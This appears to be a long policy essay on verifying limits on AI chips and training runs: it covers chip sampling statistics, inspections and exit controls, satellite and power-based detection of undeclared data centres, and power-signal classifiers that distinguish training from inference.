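Sampling therefore takes little work to find large losses but is nearly useless for small ones. A small team could probably do about 300 checks in a few days. Checking compliance with the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would take much more work, because inspectors would have to check about one chip in six to be 95% sure of noticing that 16 H100s were missing.

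Inspectors can also spread their checks over several months. If 1,000 chips are missing and the team checks 100 at random each month, it has a 63% chance of finding a missing one in the first month and about a 95% chance within three months. The team makes the same 300 checks as it would in one large visit, but it might also detect chips removed after the first month. However, it may take longer to detect chips that were already missing at the first visit.

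The number of checks needed depends mainly on the proportion of chips missing, so many small sites require more checks than one large one. To detect a 1% loss at a site with 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 260 of them. Doing this at each of 100 such sites would take about 26,000 checks, compared with 300 at a single site holding all 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of data centres to simplify monitoring. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

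If inspectors sample each site separately, a state could try to exploit this by taking a few chips from each of many sites. Suppose it removes 100 chips from each of ten sites that hold 100,000 chips each. If inspectors check 300 chips at each site, they have only about a 26% chance of finding a loss at any particular site, but a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip across all ten. Shavit similarly recommends that, when companies might jointly carry out a forbidden training run, the verifier treat all their chips as a single stock.

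These calculations assume that inspectors check individual chips, but owners are more likely to move whole servers, which often hold eight chips each. If 125 servers are missing from a site with 12,500, inspectors still need to check about 300 servers for a 95% chance of finding a gap, and reading all eight serial numbers in each adds little to that chance. If the owner instead removes the same number of chips by taking one from each of 1,000 servers, inspectors need to open only 36 servers for the same chance. An owner trying to avoid detection would therefore do better to take whole servers.

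### Where the sampling idea came from

In 2023, Shavit proposed randomly sampling AI chips for a different purpose, to find any that had been used in a forbidden training run, even if they had never left their racks. Each chip's firmware would occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in its memory. The owner would have to explain each snapshot with a record of the training that produced it, so finding one chip from a forbidden run could expose the whole run.

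Shavit's formula for the sample size multiplies the share of chips in the run by the chance that a participating chip holds a useful snapshot. If a chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one within a month. Larger runs need more chips, so they are easier to catch. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need about 24,300 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within 30 days. They would need only 60 to have the same chance of catching a run roughly 400 times larger.

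He also estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find training runs of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. But these estimates depend on trustworthy snapshots. Once a chip's governance is broken, its owner may be able to erase or forge them, leaving inspectors with only the serial number and any signs of tampering. Sampling could still reveal missing chips, but inspectors could no longer rely on it to learn what the remaining chips had computed.

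### What a sample can miss

Even a very large sample cannot reveal diverted chips that the owner has brought back in time for the visit. Eight-chip servers holding a thousand chips weigh about 16 tonnes in total, which a few lorries can carry. The owner also has to reinstall and reconnect the servers, but a week's notice might be enough to bring them back from a neighbouring country and get them running.

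Shorter notice limits how far away the chips can be, much as a fast reply does in a ping-based check. With a few hours' notice, an owner could probably return chips only from somewhere nearby. Unpredictable inspection dates also matter, because an owner who knows that inspectors come every January and July can use the chips elsewhere for most of the year.

The US Chip Security Act does not clearly require audits to come at short notice or on unpredictable dates. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several acceptable security mechanisms. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" need not mean random, and argues that owners could move incriminating equipment before auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection is a practical one.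 The Commerce Department could address it by requiring unannounced audits in its rules.

Interviews could help reveal chips that have left and returned, since moving hundreds of servers involves technicians, drivers and guards. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list interviews among the verification methods that need relatively little preparation, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how well the people involved can lie. Inspectors might learn more by asking several employees separately about ordinary details, such as which racks were out of service in April, and comparing the answers with maintenance records.

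The sampling formula assumes that inspectors recognise every fault they encounter, but they may miss substitute chips with copied serial numbers. If they notice only half of the substitutes they examine, they need about 600 checks instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss. If they notice none, a larger sample does not help, and the team has to rely on a performance test or a hardware fingerprint.

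A declared data centre may also contain a room of undeclared chips. Nuclear inspectors address this kind of problem with design checks, comparing a building with the plans its operator submitted. In a data centre, inspectors could measure the floor space and trace the main power cables and cooling pipes to see whether any lead somewhere unexplained. These checks work best if they start during construction, before walls and floors hide the connections.

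Finally, a permitted chip can be in the right rack and still be used for forbidden work. Shavit notes that training a beneficial model requires the same hardware as training a harmful one, and that the difference lies mostly in code and data. A prohibited customer in another country could also use a chip over the internet while it remained in an approved data centre in Malaysia.

An owner may also delay or refuse a visit. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation and presume that the owner is hiding something, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Otherwise, an owner with missing chips would have good reason to keep inspectors out and argue about procedure. Such a rule would discourage later refusals, but it would not settle whether a state would agree to admit inspectors in the first place.

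### Cameras and controlled exits

Cameras can monitor the chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart prefer that inspectors install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, to detect anyone adding, removing or modifying them. The cameras would need seals and their own secure storage or signing keys, since the operator controls the building and its power supply. A camera can show a technician removing a server but usually cannot identify the chips inside, so someone has to match the recording with maintenance records and serial numbers.

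Controlling a site's exits is a more direct way to keep chips in place, and the INF Treaty is the best precedent. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and monitored what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant.

The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to make the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked similar from the outside, so the Americans could inspect vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, open as many as eight missile canisters a year, and use an X-ray machine to look inside the others. In March 1990 Soviet officials moved missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them, because of a dispute over how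 the new machine should operate. The two governments later settled the dispute, and the monitoring continued.

This arrangement lasted 13 years between rival states, at plants doing secret military work. The inspectors stayed mostly at the perimeter, so neither side had to show the other how it built its missiles. A similar arrangement at a data centre would reveal little about the models or customers inside. Scher and Thiergart cite the comparable exit monitoring under START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They think data centres' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them, and they estimate that this could be ready in less than two years.

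But chips are much easier to carry than missiles. A missile of the kind made at Votkinsk needed a railway wagon or a very large lorry. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and a single chip module fits in a bag. Staff and contractors pass through the gates every day, and broken equipment regularly leaves for repair, so inspectors would have to examine outgoing equipment and search or X-ray bags.

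Even imperfect searches could stop a large diversion. Suppose an owner has employees carry out 1,000 chips two at a time, which takes 500 trips. If each search has a 1% chance of finding the chips, and the searches are independent, the inspectors have more than a 99% chance of catching at least one employee. The owner would do better to hide the chips in a few lorry-loads of ordinary equipment, so inspectors should give most of their attention to large shipments. They would also need to be sure they knew every exit.

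### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War shows how little a good record at declared sites can prove about the rest of a country. Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections. About twice a year, inspectors visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, checked the reactor fuel, and found no diversion of the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the routine inspections did not cover.

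Iraq also planned to exploit the months between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and make a bomb. The war interrupted the work, and the fuel was still there afterwards. If the plan had succeeded, the next inspection would have revealed the diversion, but possibly too late to stop Iraq from building the weapon. A chip verifier faces the same problem if an owner can finish a forbidden training run between visits.

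After the war, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. An Iraqi defector had described the enrichment programme to the United States, and satellite images showed Iraq moving large pieces of equipment. In June 1991 inspectors followed this information to a military site near Fallujah, where they photographed trucks leaving with enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

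In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access in countries that accept it. They generally need to give 24 hours' notice to visit a location, but only two hours' notice to see another building at a site they are already inspecting. The two-hour rule would be valuable at a data centre with a suspicious locked room, but to find an undeclared data centre, inspectors would first need to know where to look. Before 1991 the IAEA had the legal power to request special inspections in Iraq, but it had never used that power to look for an undeclared site.

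## Finding undeclared data centres from power and cooling

The best physical clue to an undeclared data centre is the heat from its chips, which turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off as much heat as 5,000 two-kilowatt electric heaters, and without cooling its chips would overheat and shut down within minutes. The heat normally leaves through fans, chillers or cooling towers outdoors or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph the equipment.

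### Estimating a site's size from its cooling equipment

Epoch AI has built its public database of large data centres mostly on this idea. Its researchers usually start with a written clue, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. In one case, press reports placed new Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers found a large area of freshly cleared land in satellite images of the county and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centres they came across while looking for a Meta one in an Ohio business park.

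Analysts look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre for commercial images, so narrowing the search before buying them saves money. Local permits can then confirm the address and the planned size.

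The next step is to turn the cooling equipment into an estimate of computing power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The researchers then calculate

IT power = number of units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The overhead is there because the cooling also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, the researchers infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

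One building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by the usual industry conversion.

Most estimates will not be that close. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another estimate for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of the other one. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

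Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI initially applied its cooling-tower model to a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centre is harder to assess because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but for now it is an important exception to the rule that large AI sites have visible cooling.

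### From 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. The table shows their findings and, for the largest size, adds comparisons from Scher and colleagues.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Sites with a similar power demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large outdoor installations | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants |
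| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial customers in the United States alone |

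The data-centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought their figure for sites above 10 megawatts was probably too low.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in free satellite images, and the press has often reported on such sites. A site with 10,000 can have a floor area of only around 2,000 square metres, but its cooling looks unusual for a building that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

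The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not look unusual, because its air-cooled chillers are the same long boxes that stand on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Its air-conditioning units are a type found on 43% of American commercial buildings, and nothing outside would suggest that it holds AI chips.

Scher and colleagues similarly consider a site with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Their draft timetable has the parties register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These are expert judgements that nobody has tested in practice, and they assume a cooperative start, with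 each government searching its own territory.

The limit of about 10 megawatts comes mainly from one experiment. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

Four misses are too few to say much about small sites. A classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest missed site was well below 10 megawatts, so the real threshold could be anywhere from just above 3 megawatts to 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies or a more determined search might find smaller sites.

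### The problem of false leads

Koopmanschap and Barten report how many data centres the classifier found but not how often it mistook something else for one, which matters at least as much when searching a whole country.

Suppose a verifier runs a classifier over one million buildings, ten of which are undeclared data centres. The classifier finds all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Inspectors then have about 10,000 false leads, such as factories and hospitals, and only roughly one lead in 1,000 is genuine. If 100 teams each visited two buildings a week, they would need almost a year to get through the list.

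A national search could easily involve more than a million buildings. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used a public map outlining over 64 million US buildings to locate American data centres. A verifier could exclude most of these as too small, but a minimum size of 2,000 square metres would still leave a great many shops, schools and warehouses.

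A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If the verifier also checks electricity use, and this check wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings, only about 100 of the 10,000 false leads remain. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power data as independent. That assumption seems too optimistic for false alarms. A paper mill has large cooling equipment because it uses a lot of energy, so a mill flagged by the first test is more likely than other buildings to be flagged by the second.

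The first search would be the most expensive, because new data centres take many months to build and later searches could concentrate on cleared land, new buildings and new cooling equipment. Epoch AI largely avoids this problem by starting from news and documents, which is efficient but depends on somebody having mentioned the site.

### Who has to cooperate

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods into three groups by what they require from the country under suspicion. The first group, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means, needs little or no access and includes satellites. The second needs the country's approval, and the third depends on rules about the hardware itself. Breaking the chips' controls undermines the third group but does not affect satellites.

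Infrared satellites can also observe a site without the state's permission. Scher and Thiergart point out that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. A thermal image can therefore help show whether a finished building is in use. They think this method could be ready in under a year, but doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. Aircraft and drones can take images from closer range, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to tell whether a site is operating. However, a state can refuse aircraft and drones access to its airspace.

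Utility records would help identify data centres, because their power demand is high and almost flat around the clock, while an office uses much less power at night. Other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, also have flat demand. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with individual sites drawing up to 500 megawatts. There are few enough candidates with large loads that inspectors could visit them all, and Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter if necessary.

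A government can order the utilities on its own territory to hand over their records, but an American export regulator investigating a site in Malaysia needs help from the Malaysian authorities or the local electricity company. Under a treaty between rivals, the records may come from a utility that the suspected government controls, so the verifier would have to judge whether they were complete. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

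Sensors on the ground can pick up sound or vibration from cooling fans and compressors. Huawei's largest data centre, in China's Guizhou province, looks like a small European town with a clock tower, and The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes a low, permanent hum as the clue to what it is. But the hum can only be heard close to the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider such sensors useful for confirming a suspicion but of little use in a search.

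### What outsiders could tell about Huawei's Horinger site

Cottier and Bye (2026) tested the satellite method in China, the country where a treaty body would need it most. Their November study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used commercial images and public documents to examine a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The researchers saw few cooling towers in the North zone and concluded that its buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips, since modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had dense cooling on their roofs. Using the cooling model, the researchers estimated that these four had a combined IT power capacity of 286 megawatts.

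The images also gave clues about which buildings were running. In one, water vapour appeared to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan is turning because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, also mentions cars parked in front of one building. The researchers concluded that three of the four buildings were in use and that the fourth would probably come into use in December.

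Cottier and Bye then estimated the number of chips of each type, using Huawei's sales over time and assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

This is an impressive estimate from people who never entered the site. The images also gave early warning, showing land clearing in October 2023, about 20 months before the first building was running. But the top of the confidence interval is almost four times the bottom, so the estimate would be consistent with Huawei declaring either 60,000 or 120,000 H100-equivalents. It would also be too imprecise to detect that somebody had moved 10,000 chips out.

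The type of chip is also inferred. The three working buildings use an estimated 170 megawatts, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. The same power would support around 170,000 H100s, and the roofs would look the same. Heim and Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a data centre, and the evidence from Horinger largely supports this. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see chips, but argues that satellite images can still be used to check construction and roughly estimate capacity, which the evidence from Horinger also supports.

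The detection limit also depends on chip efficiency, because cooling equipment indicates a site's power use, not its computing capacity. At Horinger's efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, a ratio that would put over 8,000 in a 10-megawatt site. Its projection for 2028, with newer chips, would put about 23,000 in the same site. A state limited to less efficient chips is therefore easier to monitor, since it needs more power for the same computing capacity.

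Ownership can also be hard to establish. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that the chips possibly belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found just two sites likely to match or exceed Horinger, though their search cannot rule out a large site elsewhere.

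### Obscure sites and concealed ones

Huawei did not hide Horinger, where construction began with an official ceremony and the local government announced when a building had passed its completion checks. The study therefore shows how well the method works on sites that are merely obscure, where the owner publishes little and few outsiders have looked. More money and analysts can overcome much of that obscurity. Deliberate concealment is a different problem because the owner knows what the verifier looks for and plans the site accordingly.

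Export regulators will often be looking for data centres that are little known rather than deliberately hidden. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes plans for new sites mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. American rules restricted the export of those chips to China, but local authorities had approved the projects. The companies therefore had no obvious need to hide the buildings from their own government, though the chips' suppliers had good reason to hide the sales. If the projects broke a treaty that China had signed, the same companies and officials would have much more reason for secrecy.

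Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. The stock of untraced chips is large enough to fill several such sites. They say it is very uncertain how much concealment could achieve, so their conclusion is better read as a warning against overconfidence than as an estimate of how likely a hidden site is.

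Outside analysts have found secretive construction before. In July 2021, one publicly identified a field of missile silos near Hami, in western China, according to an article from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. But a silo field is much easier to find than a data centre because it spreads a repeated pattern over a large area of open desert.

### People, suppliers and money

Scher and colleagues argue that the people who build and run a hidden data centre could report it, whatever it looks like. The work involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers, and even a carefully compartmentalised state project needs many of them. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters down to 16 H100-equivalents, whereas they expect satellites to be of some use at 1,000 and none at 100.

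The more people know about a site, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 500 people know and each has an independent 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 50 people, it is about 10%. These figures are invented, and the true chance per person would depend on how well a treaty protected informants and how severely their own government punished them. Small sites are probably harder to find this way too, because fewer people know about them, so Scher and colleagues' high rating for clusters of 16 seems generous.

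Details of Chinese data centres sometimes leak. In September 2026, people familiar with the matter described DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it was still building in Inner Mongolia (TechNode 2026, citing Bloomberg). But this was a commercial project, and the sources probably risked much less than someone exposing a secret state programme would.

Suppliers are a second source. Baker and colleagues note that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the records of companies that sell them could point to a site missing from the register. The payments would also be large. In Epoch AI's cost model, the largest AI data centres cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At the same rate, a 10-megawatt site would cost around $380 million. Even an owner who already had the chips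 would need to spend about $120 million on land, buildings and utility works, and those payments would normally appear in somebody's accounts.

A state can weaken several of these traces by keeping a project within its own agencies and suppliers, so a verifier should not multiply their chances of failure as if they were independent. Baker and colleagues expect the available methods to have difficulty detecting a well-hidden site with strong operational security. The verifier also needs access to the evidence. Domestic tax authorities and police can demand company accounts, but a treaty body would depend on what governments chose to share, and an intelligence service may withhold a good lead to protect its source.

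## Telling what declared chips are doing without trusting them

An operator could switch 50,000 chips from serving an approved model to training a forbidden one without moving any of them, and neither the register nor the seals would show it. A treaty that allows inference and limits training therefore also needs a way to find out what the chips in declared racks are doing.

An export regulator often needs to know who is using the chip. Sensors help much less with that question than with what the chip is doing, because a banned customer's training run draws the same power as an approved customer's. Research on monitoring how chips are used has mostly focused on treaties.

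### Readings from the chip's own sensors

Nvidia chips already report their power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings reveal training. They recorded nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, and used the data to build a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into types. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The hardest disguises to detect came from an evader who knew exactly how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The classifier caught 43% to 87% of these when it had not seen the particular disguise before.

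It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods without training. At that rate, a chip running honest inference all day would be wrongly flagged in about 88 of its 2,880 half-minute periods. A verifier would have to look for repeated flags rather than act on a single one.

All these figures assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that when the suspect owns the hardware, this requires a way of reading the counters that the owner cannot tamper with, a signature from a key in the hardware, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. A break in the governance can remove all three. A better classifier would not help then, because it would be analysing forged readings or old ones recorded during honest inference.

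Counter readings are still of some use when the suspect is a cloud customer and the verifier trusts the cloud company. The customer normally controls only its own programs, while the company controls the rest of the machine and reads the counters itself. A cooperative cloud company could therefore look for customers training in secret even if the chips' signing keys had leaked. This is more likely to help an export regulator than a treaty body, because under a treaty the cloud company and its government may be hiding the training together.

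### Why training shows in the power supply

Off-chip sensors still work after a break, and they can detect training because training and inference use power differently.

Inference consists of a forward pass, in which the model turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's weights should change, and an optimizer update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as running inference on it. The verifier can't distinguish training from inference by this difference alone, because it doesn't know how much text the chip processed. The optimizer update is more distinctive because the chip spends most of it moving numbers to and from memory, which briefly lowers its power draw, and inference has no equivalent step.

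The power draw of a large training run also has a slower rhythm, which repeats about once a second. Thousands of chips compute at the same time, exchange their results, and then start the next cycle together, drawing more power while computing than while communicating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model in which the chips' power falls by roughly 30% during communication. If one such run filled a 100-megawatt site, the site's demand could swing by 20 megawatts or more every second. Inference has no comparable rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

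### A probe on a single chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

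They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, a range that reflects differences between the 17 models. An extra rule that checks for the dip during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp added the rule specifically to catch that disguise, so it may work less well against a new one.

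The disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69% compared with ordinary training of the same model, so a run would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same hardware. An operator might accept this for one important model, but the delay would give the verifier more time to find other evidence.

The probe works on existing chips because it only has to clamp onto a cable, but a site may need many of them. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping errors small may require a probe for every chip, while one per rack might be enough if larger errors are acceptable. A site with 100,000 chips could therefore need 100,000 probes, all protected by seals and cameras.

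A fast probe might also reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used such physical signals to recover AI models' designs and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. An operator would have good reason to insist that the recordings stay in the building and that only the classifier's result leaves.

### One meter for a whole data centre

A meter on the main power supply would be much easier to install and guard than thousands of probes. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data, because they had no measurements from a real facility. The training part of their simulation follows published descriptions of data-centre power, but they had to design the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

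Kimpson and colleagues search the power readings for the rhythm of training. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they use a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes. With moderate drift, a test for one fixed frequency found only 23% of the simulated training. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run.

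The meter can be fairly simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The meter must also sit between the chips and any large battery, because data centres may install batteries to help the grid by smoothing their demand, and these could remove the signal.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of disguising training. Most had little effect, but the strongest hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Combining the 288 recordings from a full day caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Watching for longer would have caught almost none of the rest.

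This disguise does not slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same amount of computation. In a test with a small language model (30 million parameters), the version of the disguise that was hardest to detect needed 93% more computation to reach the same performance. At that rate, a 100-day training run would take 193 days on the same chips. Another version needed 267% more computation, and the verifier caught every run that used it within six hours. Nobody knows whether a frontier model would need a similar amount of extra computation.

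The size of the hidden run also matters. In the main simulations, it accounted for 90% of the site's AI load. The method also caught every run in tests where the share was as low as 20%, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test smaller shares. At a site with 100,000 chips, 20% is 20,000 chips, so the study gives no detection rate for a run on 1,000.

A detection also does not prove that the operator was training a forbidden model. Some inference, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, has a regular cycle, and so do some non-AI programs. The site may also be allowed to do small amounts of training, which would produce the same kind of signal. The verifier would need to ask the operator for an explanation and then check it.

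A facility meter works with existing chips and reveals little about the operator's models or customers. It shows how busy the site is and, when it detects training, how long each cycle takes.

### Comparing the signal with declared work

The classifiers learn to recognise training from examples, and they can go wrong on workloads that were not among those examples. For example, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings, made on the same chip model but with somewhat different equipment and workloads. One classifier flagged all of the ordinary prompt processing as training. The other raised few of these false alarms but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

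Kimpson tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had proposed. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the verifier records the chip's power signal while the chip does that work. The verifier then flags any later signal that looks different from the recording. This method needs no examples of forbidden training, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise such training.

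He made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200. The declared work was processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it also found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, which is too little to establish a useful false-alarm rate. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The verifier would need to combine signals from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

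The method also depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, and a verifier would quickly notice such a mistake. But if the recordings contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to attend the recordings and make sure the chip was doing only what the operator had declared. They should also occasionally run some known training to check that the monitor still responds, although passing this test does not guarantee that it would catch a better-hidden run.

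Recordings from a single day are not enough. In a smaller test, a monitor based on one short session flagged 29% of honest work of the same kind on other days. Commercial operators would also have to declare many more kinds of work than there were for Kimpson's small model, and would have to add a recording for each new kind. An alarm would mean only that the chip had done something undeclared, which could be an innocent software test.

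This approach works on existing chips without the operator handing over its models or data. The operator has to tell the verifier what kinds of work it runs and let inspectors watch while the chips do it.

### How much hidden work a meter can miss

Measuring how much computation a chip has done is a different task from recognising training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power meter is bad at this task, because the energy needed for one operation varies so much. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even for 16-bit numbers alone, a common format in AI, the range was 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules.

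The verifier knows the total energy and how many operations the operator declared. The largest number of hidden operations that the energy reading could miss is

H = [D × (e₁ − e₀) + U] ÷ h

where D is the number of declared operations, e₁ and e₀ are the highest and lowest energy that each of them might have used, U is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, and h is the lowest energy that a hidden operation could use. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which sets a separate limit. The lower of the two limits applies.

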